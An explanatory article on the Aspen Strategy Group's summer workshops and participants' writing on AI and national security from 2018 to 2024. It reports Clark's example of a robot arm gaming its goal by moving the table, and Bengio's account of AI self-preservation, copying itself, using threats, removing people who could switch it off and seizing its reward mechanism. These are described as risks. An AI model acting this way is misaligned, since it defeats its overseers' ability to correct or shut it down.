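# The Aspen Strategy Group's summer workshops on emerging technology and artificial intelligence

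## What are the Aspen Strategy Group's summer workshops, and who takes part?

The Aspen Strategy Group (ASG) is the foreign-policy and national-security programme of the Aspen Institute, an American non-profit organisation. Every year it gathers fifty or more former and serving officials, scholars, executives and journalists, normally in Aspen, Colorado, to discuss one subject for about three days. The subject was emerging technology in August 2018 and July 2023, and artificial intelligence (AI) in July 2024. The discussions are private and off the record. The public has only the papers, lectures and newspaper columns that participants wrote around the meetings, and each of these gives its author's views, not the group's.

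The ASG grew out of an annual meeting on Cold War arms control. According to the Aspen Institute's *About the Aspen Strategy Group*, the strategist Paul Doty started the meeting at the institute in 1971, and by the early 1980s it had become a nonpartisan forum for academics, experts and officials. Three men turned it into the ASG in 1984: William Perry, later secretary of defense; Brent Scowcroft, who had been President Ford's national security adviser; and the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye. Nye (2022), in *The Origins and Culture of the Aspen Strategy Group*, recalls that by then the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Ronald Reagan's rhetoric had ended the bipartisan consensus on arms control, while millions of people protested in the streets out of fear of nuclear war.

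Nye still co-chaired the group at the time of the 2018 workshop, with Condoleezza Rice, secretary of state under George W. Bush. Nye died in 2025, and Rice now co-chairs the group with Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China. The executive director is Anja Manuel, a principal in the consultancy that Rice co-founded.

### How a workshop runs

According to the Aspen Strategy Group's *Summer Workshop*, members, outside experts and administration officials spend the three days in roundtable sessions, with keynote talks, panels and time for informal conversation. Attendance is by invitation only. Each workshop includes a lecture in memory of the Harvard historian Ernest May. The former defence secretary Ash Carter gave the lecture that opened the 2018 workshop, and the ASG has published several of these lectures in full.

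For many years the ASG commissioned papers in advance, and the group argued over them in Aspen. In *Technology and National Security*, the book of the 2018 workshop, Bitounis and Price (2019) thank the chapter authors for coming to Aspen to have their ideas challenged and then editing their papers in response. The book came out in February 2019, six months after the meeting. Since 2023 the collections have appeared online, about three months after the workshop, and mix original essays with articles that participants published elsewhere. The Aspen Strategy Group's *Rapid Technological Change and Its Impact on U.S. National Security Strategy* (2023) has six original essays and eight outside items, including Senate testimony and a recorded debate. The change matters to anyone who reads the collections as a guide to the discussion, because the group challenged the 2018 chapters before they were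 printed but may never have challenged a newspaper column that a participant wrote some weeks after a workshop.

The ASG also presents the Aspen Security Forum, which is separate from the summer workshops. Aspen Public Radio's *Tune in for Special Broadcasts from the 2026 Aspen Security Forum* (2026) describes the Forum as a public venue, held every year since 2010. The Forum publishes its agenda, names its speakers and puts its sessions online. More than 600 people attended the 2026 Forum in person and thousands watched remotely, according to the Aspen Strategy Group's *The Weekly Leaf* (2026). Mertz (2026) reports in *Aspen Security Forum will not return to Aspen in 2027* that the Forum will move to Napa, California, that year because Aspen's airport is closing for six months.

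The two events are easy to confuse because they can fall in the same week. In 2025 the Forum ran from 15 to 18 July and the workshop from 18 to 21 July. The Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025) records that staff of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI spoke on a Forum panel that week, but speaking on a public panel is not evidence that they attended the private workshop.

### Themes from 2016 to 2026

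The workshop used to meet in August. It met online in 2020, met in the autumn in 2021, and has met in July since 2022. The Aspen Strategy Group lists attendance as over seventy in 2020, over sixty in 2021, and over fifty each year from 2022 to 2025.

| Year | Dates | Theme | Place of technology and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | August | Reform of national-security decision-making | None evident |
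| 2017 | Summer | Threats to the liberal world order | One topic among several |
| 2018 | 3–7 August | Technology and national security | Main subject, with AI prominent |
| 2019 | Summer | US-China relations | 5G networks and China's technological rise |
| 2020 | 31 July and 3 August, online | Race and democracy in the US, China, the world economy, foreign policy for 2021 | None evident |
| 2021 | 29 September–1 October | The state of democracy | A session on technology and misinformation |
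| 2022 | 22–25 July | A new rules-based order | None evident |
| 2023 | 21–24 July | Rapid technological change and US security strategy | Main subject |
| 2024 | 19–22 July | National security in the age of AI | AI was the whole subject |
| 2025 | 18–21 July | US-China competition | A session on technological rivalry; essays on AI adoption and cyberwar |
| 2026 | From about 12 July | The Western Hemisphere | None evident |

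The 2026 dates are inferred from that year's Ernest May lecture, the Aspen Strategy Group's *The 3 R's of America's Home Hemisphere* (2026), which is dated 12 July and refers to "the next two days" of discussion. In it, Robert Zoellick, a former World Bank president, gave a history of America's policy towards its neighbours. When the group announced the collection of papers that followed, Manuel spoke of trade, supply chains, energy, migration, crime and drugs. The collection may include an essay on technology, but technology was plainly not the focus of the meeting.

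The group had already looked at digital technology before 2018. Its 2011 workshop dealt with cyberspace, and the ASG commissioned papers for it on cybercrime, cyberwar and internet freedom.

Five terms recur in writing on AI and security. Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run an AI system. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a broad range of cognitive skills. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people across those skills.

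### Who attends

No participant list or detailed agenda is public for the 2018, 2023 or 2024 workshop. For recent years, the Aspen Strategy Group provides only a head count and the participants' fields. It has been more open in the past. *China's March on the 21st Century*, its report on the 2006 workshop, included the agenda and eleven revised papers.

The 2018 book lists 41 members besides the group's leaders, including three sitting senators (the Democrats Dianne Feinstein and Jack Reed and the Republican Dan Sullivan) and executives from Goldman Sachs, Bridgewater and Hyatt. The list is only limited evidence of who took part, because any of them may have missed that August's workshop.

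The ASG indicates most clearly that its authors attended for 2018, when the editors wrote that the chapter authors "came to Aspen". For 2023, it credits the outside articles to "our meeting participants". The ASG's *Intelligent Defense* (2024) presents its pieces as the work of ASG members and of experts "who joined us" at the workshop. A press release from the same day, the Aspen Institute's *The New Battlefield; AI and the Future of Global Warfare* (2024), lists seven people who contributed to the collection separately from seven who published elsewhere after the meeting.

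A byline alone is weaker evidence that someone attended. The 2023 page includes a debate between the economists Lawrence Summers and Benn Steil but doesn't show that Steil was in Aspen. Andy Yakulis, General David Petraeus's co-author in 2024, is missing from the list of people the ASG thanks. So is Zack Cooper, whose *Foreign Affairs* article appears in the ASG's *Meeting China Anew* (2025). The table therefore omits anyone whose only link to a meeting is a byline in a table of contents, and its last column gives the kind of work that connects each person to the workshop.

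| Meeting | Name | Post at the time | Link to the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Ash Carter | Director, Belfer Center, Harvard; former defence secretary | Gave the May lecture |
| 2018 | Jason Matheny | Until that year, director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm | Chapter |
| 2018 | Jack Clark | OpenAI, working on policy | Chapter |
| 2018 | Jared Cohen | Chief executive, Jigsaw (part of Google's parent company) | Chapter |
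| 2018 | Diana Farrell | Chief executive, JPMorgan Chase Institute | Chapter |
| 2018 | John Dowdy | Senior partner, McKinsey & Company | Chapter |
| 2018 | Penny Pritzker | Chairman, PSP Partners; former commerce secretary | Chapter |
| 2018 | John Deutch | Professor, MIT; former CIA director | Chapter |
| 2023 | Bonnie Jenkins | Under secretary of state for arms control | Original essay |
| 2023 | Elizabeth Allen | Under secretary of state for public diplomacy | Original essay |
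| 2023 | Doug Beck | Director, Defense Innovation Unit, Pentagon | Outside article |
| 2023 | Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND | Outside article |
| 2023 | Jeff Alstott | Researcher, RAND | Senate testimony |
| 2023 | Christian Brose | Chief strategy officer, Anduril | Outside article |
| 2023 | Gary Marcus | Professor emeritus, New York University | Outside article |
| 2023 | Rafael Reif | Former president, MIT | Outside article |
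| 2024 | Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal | Original essay |
| 2024 | Kent Walker | President of global affairs, Google | Original essay |
| 2024 | Chris Coons | US senator (Democrat) | Original essay |
| 2024 | Graham Allison | Professor, Harvard | Original essay |
| 2024 | Jennifer Ewbank | Former CIA deputy director for digital innovation | Original essay |
| 2024 | Radha Plumb | Chief digital and AI officer, Pentagon | Article with Doug Beck |
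| 2024 | Steve Bowsher | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel, which invests for the intelligence agencies | Outside article |
| 2024 | Mark Esper | Partner, Red Cell Partners; former defence secretary | Outside article |
| 2024 | David Petraeus | Partner, KKR; former CIA director | Outside article |

The table lists only people who published, so it surely leans towards those with something to argue in public. It leaves out people who came to listen or whose jobs kept them from writing. It also shows how freely people in the group's circle move between government and business. In 2018 Brose was on the membership list as staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Five years later he was writing as an executive of Anduril, which sells drones and other autonomous systems to the armed forces.

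### The argument over closed doors

The founders chose private, off-the-record talks, a choice the Aspen Institute calls "a key reason for our success" and credits with keeping the most senior people coming. A senator or serving official who thinks aloud in front of cameras risks political damage with every concession to the other party, and a group that wants Republicans and Democrats to change each other's minds has to reduce that risk. The 2018 editors make a similar claim when they write that at the seminar table politics still stops "at the water's edge". Both statements come from the organisers, though, and outsiders cannot check whether the talks are candid because they are off the record.

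Readers of the ASG's books cannot tell whether most participants agreed with an essay or almost none did. In the introduction to the 2018 book, Nye, Rice and Burns report that "some of our participants" wanted the defence budget to reflect future needs, but they don't name those participants, say how many there were or describe how the others replied. The ASG says that its books contain the "ideas and conclusions" of each meeting, yet its 2024 collection carries a disclaimer that the authors' opinions are their own and do not reflect the views of all participants, the ASG or the institute.

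This matters more because several authors have a stake in the policies they discuss. Walker wrote on AI policy as a Google executive, and Brose argued for cheaper weapons in large numbers while working for a company that makes them. Some authors also worked for organizations that funded the work. The 2018 book lists fifteen sponsors and funders, including foundations such as Markle, Stanton and Clermont, wealthy individuals, and two corporate names, McKinsey & Company and the JPMorgan Chase Institute, the bank's research arm. Among the authors, Farrell ran the JPMorgan Chase Institute, and Dowdy and his co-author Chandru Krishnamurthy worked for McKinsey. The family foundation of Thomas Pritzker, a member of the group, is also listed. The book doesn't list the amounts, and there is no evidence that a sponsor shaped a chapter. But the editors say the book would not have been possible without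 this support, and with no record of the discussion, readers have to take its independence on trust.

Anderson reported in *SITREP*, an issue of the Strategic News Service newsletter, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred all serving Pentagon officials from speaking at the public Forum in July 2025, one day before it opened. The Pentagon spokesperson Kingsley Wilson said the Forum "promotes the evil of globalism" and hatred of the president, and that the department would not lend legitimacy to an organisation that invites former officials whom the department blames for failures at home and abroad. The organisers replied that they had invited senior members of the administration, including several at cabinet level, and said "our invitations remain open". Anderson, who attended and plainly sympathises with the Forum, thought the Pentagon had hurt itself most, because officials use such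 gatherings to share "truly honest" views off the record.

Neither statement mentions the workshop, which began on the day the Forum ended, and it is not known whether the order kept anyone away from it. There is weak evidence that it did, because serving Pentagon officials wrote for the 2023 and 2024 collections but not for the 2025 one. That could easily be chance, since the 2025 collection had about a dozen authors and a different theme. Other parts of the administration did not stay away for long. The Aspen Security Forum's *2026 Agenda* (2026) lists the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and the chairman of the Pentagon's own advisory Defense Policy Board, Robert Lighthizer.

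## What did the August 2018 workshop say about artificial intelligence?

Nye, Rice and Burns draw three conclusions from the August 2018 meeting in their introduction to the book Bitounis and Price edited. The United States should modernise its armed forces and the way it buys weapons. It should prepare for conflicts in which rivals use cyberattacks and disinformation alongside or instead of conventional force. It should also rebuild the innovation triangle, the partnership of government, universities and private companies behind American technology since the Second World War. AI is relevant to all three because private companies are developing it, China has announced that it intends to lead the field, and the Pentagon was struggling to buy it.

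The three write in the introduction that the Senate had approved a defence budget of nearly $716 billion that June, and that less than 1 percent of the military's budget goes to science and technology research. They must be using a narrow definition, because in the same book Carter puts the Pentagon's research and development at some $80 billion a year, about 11 percent of $716 billion, though much of that pays for developing particular weapons.

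The columnist David Ignatius, a member of the group, gives the best public account of how participants argued about this. Ignatius (2018) wrote in *The Washington Post* on 7 August that Brose, then still a Senate aide, had presented a paper arguing that America relied on a few expensive crewed ships and aircraft that "would have been familiar to Dwight D. Eisenhower" and needed large numbers of cheap, expendable, autonomous ones instead. Brose calculated that only .006 percent of a $74 billion request for new defence spending would go to science and technology. That comes to $4.4 million, but the decimal point may be misplaced (0.6 percent would be $444 million). Ignatius also cites a National Science Foundation estimate that research took 18 percent of the Pentagon's research and development budget in 2015 and major systems 81 percent. Applied to Carter's $80 billion, 18 percent would be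 about 2 percent of the whole defence budget, twice the ceiling in the introduction. The complaint that old kinds of weapon crowd out new ones holds on any of these figures, but each figure should be quoted with its definition.

### Ash Carter on steering technology

Carter, a physicist before he was defence secretary, had urged the group's leaders to take up technology. His lecture starts from the claim that nobody can stop technological progress but people can shape its direction. Which technologies advance fastest depends on what motivates and rewards inventors, whether that is better health, advertising sales or national defence.

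His evidence is the move from farm to factory. It looks like a success now, he says, but it took decades, helped communism rise, filled cities with slums and failed miserably in Russia. Where it went well, he credits new laws and institutions, including child labour laws, compulsory schooling, boards of public health, trade unions and the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. He doubts that today's changes will leave decades for similar reforms, and he tells young engineers building the driverless car to save some effort for the "carless driver".

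The history supports Carter's view that markets alone did not produce the good outcome, but it is less useful for choosing institutions for AI. His most concrete suggestion concerns expert advice for Congress. Early in his career he worked at the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in the 1990s. He thinks such a body could have prepared members for the 2018 hearings with Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, which he regards as a wasted chance to work out a mix of regulation and self-regulation.

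On AI, he focuses on accountability. He imagines facing the press the morning after an airstrike killed women and children and telling them, "The machine made a mistake." Nobody would accept that, he says, and judges won't accept it from the maker of a driverless car either. He concludes that designers must build systems whose decisions people can trace. When some engineers tell him this is impossible, he replies that in almost four decades he has often heard engineers say the same about features they hadn't bothered to include.

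This is the weakest step in the lecture. Two chapters later, Clark says the field still finds many flaws only by testing systems on real-world data. The Pentagon can refuse to buy systems that nobody can explain, as Carter wants, but that doesn't mean designers already know how to build explainable ones.

Carter then discusses Google, whose employees had objected earlier that year to Project Maven, a $9 million contract to analyse drone footage with AI. The company had decided to end its support and keep its algorithms out of weapons. Carter would ask the employees to reconsider for three reasons. First, a Pentagon directive already governs autonomous weapons. Second, he argues that people who know the technology are best placed to guide the Pentagon, much as the atomic scientists built the bomb and later worked on arms control. Third, Google works in China, where he says no boundary separates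 companies from the army, so in his view its staff are already working indirectly for the People's Liberation Army.

### What the Pentagon's directive allows

Carter told the workshop that "way back in 2013 or 2014" he had issued a directive requiring a human being to make the decision in every system that could use lethal force or assist in using it, so that there would be "no literal autonomy". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) bears his signature as deputy secretary, but it is dated 21 November 2012 and its central rule is looser than he described. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

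The detailed rules confirm the difference. Under the 2012 text, weapons that choose their own targets under human supervision may defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they don't select people as targets. Autonomous weapons may also use non-lethal means such as electronic jamming against equipment. Anything more autonomous needs the approval of two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive all of that review except the legal part. The rules therefore allow a lethal weapon that picks its own targets, with senior approval. Dowdy and Krishnamurthy quote the "appropriate levels" wording correctly about sixty pages after Carter's lecture.

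This version was in force when Carter spoke. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it on 25 January 2023 and kept the central phrase. An official quoted in a Department of Defense news article called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". It did add a requirement close to Carter's demand for accountability, that designers use technology and data that the relevant staff can audit and explain. It also brought in the department's ethical principles for AI, set up a working group and required a new review when changes to an approved weapon's algorithms or targets take it beyond what officials had approved. However, supervised weapons may now defend uncrewed vehicles without senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing a chance to clear up the old ambiguity about human judgment. The criticism is fair, because the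 word "appropriate" leaves the department to decide how much judgment is enough.

This weakens Carter's first reason for Google's staff to come back. An engineer who relied on his summary would have expected a ban that does not exist. The directive also deals with weapon systems, so it may not cover software for sorting drone footage. His point about expertise doesn't depend on the directive, but it assumes the Pentagon would listen.

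### Jack Clark on unreliable machines

Clark, of OpenAI, gives the book's fullest account of how AI goes wrong. He begins with "an old story" told among scientists who have worked near national security. An intelligence agency wants software to find tanks in satellite images and tell one country's from another's. Its analysts label a large set of pictures, and the system scores 99.99 percent in tests. In the field it does worse than a coin toss. Weeks later the developers discover that the software had learned to recognise the weather, because the pictures of one country's tanks had snow and partial cloud in them and the other pictures did not.

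Clark names no agency and gives no date, so the story is best read as a parable. It illustrates how a system can fit itself to accidental patterns in its training data and fail when conditions change. Clark says this weakness is real and that researchers had not solved it in 2018.

His other example comes from OpenAI's own laboratory. Researchers trained a simulated robot arm to move a green hockey puck to a chosen point on a table. All the graphs showed success, but when the researchers watched the video, they saw that the arm was moving the table. They had defined the target as a point in space rather than a point on the table, so moving the table also brought the puck to the target. They fixed this by making the simulated table weigh 200 tons, which Clark calls a "hacky fix". This is much better evidence than the tank story, because it comes from the organisation that ran the experiment.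 It also shows a separate problem, which is that the researchers had written the task badly and could not tell from the scores, even though the robot's data were sound and it did the task as written.

Clark expected such failures to matter more as AI moved from classifying things to acting on them. A system that learns long sequences of actions without human oversight can fail in more ways, and its failures will be harder to foresee.

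Clark argues that governments might deploy such systems anyway because they are in a race. A state that thinks a rival may gain a lasting lead has a strong reason to field its system early, so each side spends less time making its system predictable. Clark asks what an "AI-Chernobyl" would look like if the damage spread across the world's networks. He offers two precedents, neither of which involved AI. The Stuxnet virus, aimed at Iranian enrichment facilities, also infected computers in other countries. NotPetya, which he tentatively attributes to the Russian government, was meant for Ukraine but did billions of dollars of damage worldwide.

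Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, shared this worry. Ignatius reports that participants discussed a paper in which Danzig warned that AI in warfare would "introduce important new risks of loss of control" and said that designers should plan for failure.

Clark's remedy is a "collaboration moonshot" in which the United States would pay for research into making AI safe, predictable and robust, and would give many of the resulting techniques to the rest of the world. He expects this to get officials, academics and companies used to working together, and to give Washington something to discuss with hostile governments, which also don't want their systems to misfire. Those discussions might lead to rules for the use of AI in conflict, and later to "safety-first" agreements with verification, like those for nuclear weapons.

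Parts of Clark's own chapter weaken the case for the plan. He says AI is innately difficult to track and control because it is software, so it is unclear what inspectors would inspect. Sharing techniques requires no inspectors, but the later agreements do. More reliable software also makes weapons more effective. If it can tell a tank from a snowfield, it is safer for bystanders but more useful to the army that owns it, and Clark himself lists faster AI development among the benefits for governments. He does leave room to withhold some techniques. How far one accepts the proposal depends mostly on whether one fears a rival's accidents more than its competence. The case for sharing is strong for the accidents Clark has in mind, which would spread across borders, but weaker for targeting software.

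### Clark's 300,000-fold increase

Clark supports his call for urgency with OpenAI's finding that the compute used for significant AI systems grew more than 300,000-fold in around six years. That is equivalent to doubling about every four months. He closes by asking how his readers might feel in six years' time, after another increase of that size.

Those six years ended in August 2024. The research group Epoch AI measured growth of four to five times a year in the compute used to train notable and frontier models between 2010 and May 2024. Another Epoch AI estimate, for AI models since 2010, is 4.4 times a year. Small differences in a yearly rate compound into large ones:

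| Growth per year | Growth over six years | Years needed for 300,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4,100-fold | 9.1 |
| 4.4 times | 7,300-fold | 8.5 |
| 5 times | 15,600-fold | 7.8 |
| 8.2 times (Clark's figure) | 300,000-fold | 6.0 |

On Epoch AI's rates, compute grew between about a twentieth and a seventieth as much as in Clark's thought experiment. The comparison is rough, because the two organisations measured different sets of systems. The slower growth does not much weaken his argument. A rise of several thousand-fold in six years is still enormous, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, still shows training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year. At that pace, a 300,000-fold increase from August 2018 would have taken until the middle of 2026, about two years later than he asked his readers to imagine.

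### Why governments struggle to keep up

Epoch AI attributes most of the growth to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware. In his chapter in Bitounis and Price, Matheny explains why it matters who spends the money. He writes mainly about biotechnology, small satellites, quantum computers and ways of enhancing human thought, and leaves AI to Clark, but he finds the same three features in all five technologies.

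The first is that commercial markets drive most of the work. Government can end up depending on them, as when supercomputers for nuclear-weapons simulations run on graphics chips that companies developed for video games. It can also be shut out, as with Google's policy on weapons. The second is dual use. An outsider has few ways to tell a legitimate biotechnology project from a weapons programme, or to know whether a computer is doing science or breaking military codes. Anyone trying to verify Clark's agreements would face the same difficulty. The third is that some of these technologies improve exponentially, while officials plan and buy on a timetable of years.

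Matheny expected that defence agencies would have to work with unfamiliar companies, intelligence agencies would have to watch foreign firms and academic laboratories, and diplomats would have to fight over technical standards. He did not call for rules on AI models, though he did in 2023.

### Dowdy and Krishnamurthy on AI in war

The two McKinsey partners make a largely economic case for uncrewed craft. An aircraft without a pilot needs no canopy or life support and can turn harder than a human body can bear. They estimate that an uncrewed combat aircraft could be half the size of a crewed one and cost a third as much. The Sea Hunter, an autonomous US Navy vessel, costs $15,000 to $20,000 a day to operate, against $700,000 for a destroyer. It costs $20 million to buy, so the navy could have ninety for the price of one $1.8 billion destroyer. These costs favour swarms, in which many small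 autonomous craft coordinate an attack on a large, expensive target. The partners admit that a Sea Hunter is far less capable than a destroyer, and their price excludes the cost of arming it. The comparison is a good reason to worry about defending destroyers, but it doesn't show that ninety Sea Hunters could replace one.

They think the duller uses of AI get too little attention. Only 14 percent of uniformed personnel have a combat specialty, and the authors estimate that AI could automate nearly 40 percent of the tasks that defence personnel perform, probably over decades. They suggest that the Pentagon and Silicon Valley build trust by starting with this uncontroversial work. McKinsey advises armed forces on reorganisation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, though the advice seems sensible.

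Dowdy and Krishnamurthy support keeping a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each use of force, but doubt that this requirement can survive. Swarms and hypersonic weapons will move too fast for people to respond, and an enemy can jam the link between weapon and operator. Automatic defences such as the Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, already fire at incoming missiles. Bans on weapons have a poor record, from the pope's prohibition of the crossbow in 1139 to the treaties against poison gas before the First World War.

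Their answer is "graduated autonomy". Some advanced naval combat systems have four settings. One is manual, two automate part of the work but need a person's permission to fire, and one fires automatically at threats the captain has defined beforehand. The captain uses the automatic setting only for attacks too large for the crew to handle and remains responsible throughout.

But the paper also reports that in past accidents officers tended to defer to the machine, which blurred responsibility. A captain who chose a setting hours earlier may be formally responsible for a shot without having judged it. The paper's figure of one civilian death for every 72 combatant deaths from drone strikes in 2016 doesn't settle the matter either, since human crews operated those drones. The paper ends by offering Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as a model, although the first law forbids a robot to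 injure a human being. Nye, Rice and Burns leave the question open, calling it "a more nuanced debate", and ask the Pentagon and private firms to build ethics into their planning.

### Jobs, disinformation and China

Several chapters deal with AI outside the armed forces. Farrell cites Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of computerisation within ten to twenty years. Pritzker and her co-author, Edward Alden, want more federal money for AI research, along with training accounts that workers could use throughout their careers. Eric Rosenbach and Katherine Mansted expect AI and plentiful personal data to make foreign propaganda far more effective. Laura Rosenberger also writes on information manipulation, and Cohen advises Western governments to study Ukraine, where Russia tries out its methods first.

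Participants left with different impressions of China. Ignatius concluded from the meeting that China was "poised to dominate" the future of warfare. John Deutch, the former CIA director, thought China was very unlikely to dominate the United States in AI, and he wanted America to innovate faster without closing its universities to foreign students. The historian Walter Isaacson, who traces the innovation triangle to the wartime science administrator Vannevar Bush, was more worried. He pointed out that federal research spending had fallen from about 1.2 percent of national income in 1976 to less than 0.8 percent in 2016.

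The figures for AI funding in Bitounis and Price conflict. Isaacson cites data that put China's share of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2017 at 48 percent and the United States' share at 38 percent. Dowdy and Krishnamurthy put the shares of investment that year at 30 percent for China and 50 percent for the United States.

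## What did participants in 2023 and 2024 say about the dangers of advanced AI and how to govern it?

The papers from the 2023 and 2024 workshops disagree most sharply over whether a government should be able to stop a company from releasing an AI model. By August 2023, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND wanted government to have that power, though he had not asked for rules on AI in 2018. His RAND colleague Jeff Alstott also wanted it. Google's Kent Walker thought existing regulators could deal with harms as they appeared. This dispute reflects a larger disagreement about how dangerous the technology is and whether America should race to build it first.

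### What Matheny and Alstott would require

Both men first worry that AI models will be stolen or leaked. In *The Washington Post*, Matheny cites LLaMA, a model that Meta intended only for researchers. At least two researchers put it online in March 2023, and Meta could not get it back. Matheny considers LLaMA fairly harmless but expects the loss of a stronger model to be much worse.

GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023) quotes at length his proposed controls on hardware, training and release. A federal regulator would track and license large concentrations of AI chips. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who rent enough computing power to build an advanced system. Developers would have to check for dangerous abilities during training, and a regulator or outside evaluator would review the finished model. Expert "red teams" would attack it to see whether it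 would, for example, help design a weapon. If it did, the developer could not release it "until safety can be assured".

A month later Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, gave a Senate subcommittee a more exact version, with six actions:

| Who would have to act | Requirement | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters | Report them to the government, secure them and identify customers running very large computations | More than 10,000 advanced AI chips |
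| Frontier developers and their hardware operators | Guard models against theft and leaks during and after training | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Frontier developers | Undergo independent assessment before, during and after training | The same |
| Government | Create a safe harbour in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | None |
| Sellers of gene-synthesis services and machines | Identify their customers | None |
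| Makers of synthetic genetic material | Screen it for pathogens | Fragments of more than 50 base pairs |

Alstott compared the independent assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches and said the government could hold back unsafe models until developers fixed them. The gene-synthesis rules are useful even if every control on AI fails, because someone with a design for a virus still has to make the virus. Alstott told the senators that existing models could help people carry out biological attacks, but cited no supporting experiment.

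The 10²⁶ threshold was several times the size of any earlier training run. Epoch AI measured fivefold yearly growth, and at that rate the largest models would cross the threshold in about a year. Better algorithms would also let smaller models do dangerous things, so the threshold would need regular revision. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report training runs above the same threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

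### Marcus's doubts about generative AI

Four days before Matheny's article appeared, Gary Marcus asked in *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* whether governments were preparing for something that might never arrive. He put the industry's revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while company valuations assumed markets worth trillions. He expected programmers to keep using the tools but other customers to become disillusioned, because the models often stated falsehoods and nobody knew how to prevent this. He warned that the United States was raising tensions with China over chips and delaying consumer protection for the sake of a technology that might disappoint.

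OpenAI's later revenue has weakened the commercial part of this argument. Marcus doubted that the company could justify a valuation of $29 billion. By the end of November 2026, its annualised revenue alone was about $50 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). But The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter.

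His complaint about reliability has held up better, although customers evidently pay for tools that still make mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time, including on close variants of a question.

Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, since a leaked model can help someone build a weapon whether or not it made money. Marcus recalls in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* that, despite his doubts, he urged the Senate in 2023 to adopt testing before large-scale deployment, ideally mandatory and independent.

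### How Bengio thinks people could lose control

In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, gives the gravest account of the risks. He discusses an OpenAI model from September 2024, so he wrote at least part of the paper after the July workshop.

Bengio begins with AI companies' attempts to automate their own research. Training a system as good as a company's best researchers might take tens of thousands of chips. The company could then use those chips to run many copies of the system at once, equivalent to hundreds of thousands of researchers working on better AI. Some experts think the step from AGI to ASI would then take between a few months and a few years. Bengio's source for that range is *Situational Awareness*, an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI.

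A thousand times as many researchers would not necessarily make progress a thousand times as fast, because they would have to share the computers they need for experiments. But there is now some evidence that the process has begun. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. That fits Bengio's argument, but the speed-up is much smaller than superintelligence within months would require.

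A capable, autonomous system given almost any long-term goal cannot reach it if people switch the system off. A good enough planner will therefore find it useful to stay on, even though nobody asked it to protect itself. Bengio takes this point from Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*. The same reasoning would favour spreading copies across the internet and using persuasion or threats to win people over. Once robots could keep the system running, the same logic might also favour getting rid of the people who could still turn it off.

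Bengio sees other ways to reach the same outcome. An operator who wants machines to replace humanity, for example, could tell a system to preserve itself. Developers train AI agents by rewarding them for success, and a capable agent might also take over the reward mechanism instead of doing the task.

Bengio says there are "mathematical reasons" to expect self-preservation. These reasons show that survival would help with most goals, but not that a trained system will pursue its goal at any cost or that developers cannot train it to accept being switched off. He is more convincing when he makes the more modest claim that no highly reliable method can guarantee a safe system, and that companies have large commercial and military incentives to build autonomous ones anyway. He also cites a survey of nearly 3,000 researchers who had published machine-learning papers, in which between 37.8 and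 51.4 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey is evidence that the worry is common among researchers, but not that it is correct.

### Four threats, and why racing makes three of them worse

Bengio sorts the dangers into four kinds because a remedy for one may make another worse. Hostile states or terrorists could use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cheap, personalised persuasion could damage democracy. Whoever controlled the first artificial superintelligence might become too strong for any court, electorate or rival state to restrain. People might also lose control of an AI, through carelessness or because someone wanted that to happen.

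Two other contributors discussed parts of this list. In *A.I. May Save Us or May Construct Viruses to Kill Us*, the columnist Nicholas Kristof writes about the danger of engineered viruses. In *AI Deepfakes*, Coons (2024) describes fake recordings of candidates in Nigeria, Chicago and Slovakia and asks Congress to pass his bill against deceptive AI-generated media in elections.

Bengio thinks a government that worries mainly about hostile users, and so tries to build AGI before they do, could greatly increase the other three dangers. Developers in a hurry have less time for safety, as Jack Clark warned in 2018, so a loss of control becomes more likely. Even a democracy that built AGI first would hold the concentrated power that Bengio fears, and fear of an adversary could help its leaders justify using that power.

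In *The National Insecurity of AI*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison offers six observations from Aspen. The first is that nobody knows how likely the worst risks are or what to do about them. The third is that the American national-security community is "virtually unanimous" that the United States must remain the leader in AI. He quotes Henry Kissinger's view that no great power has ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival.

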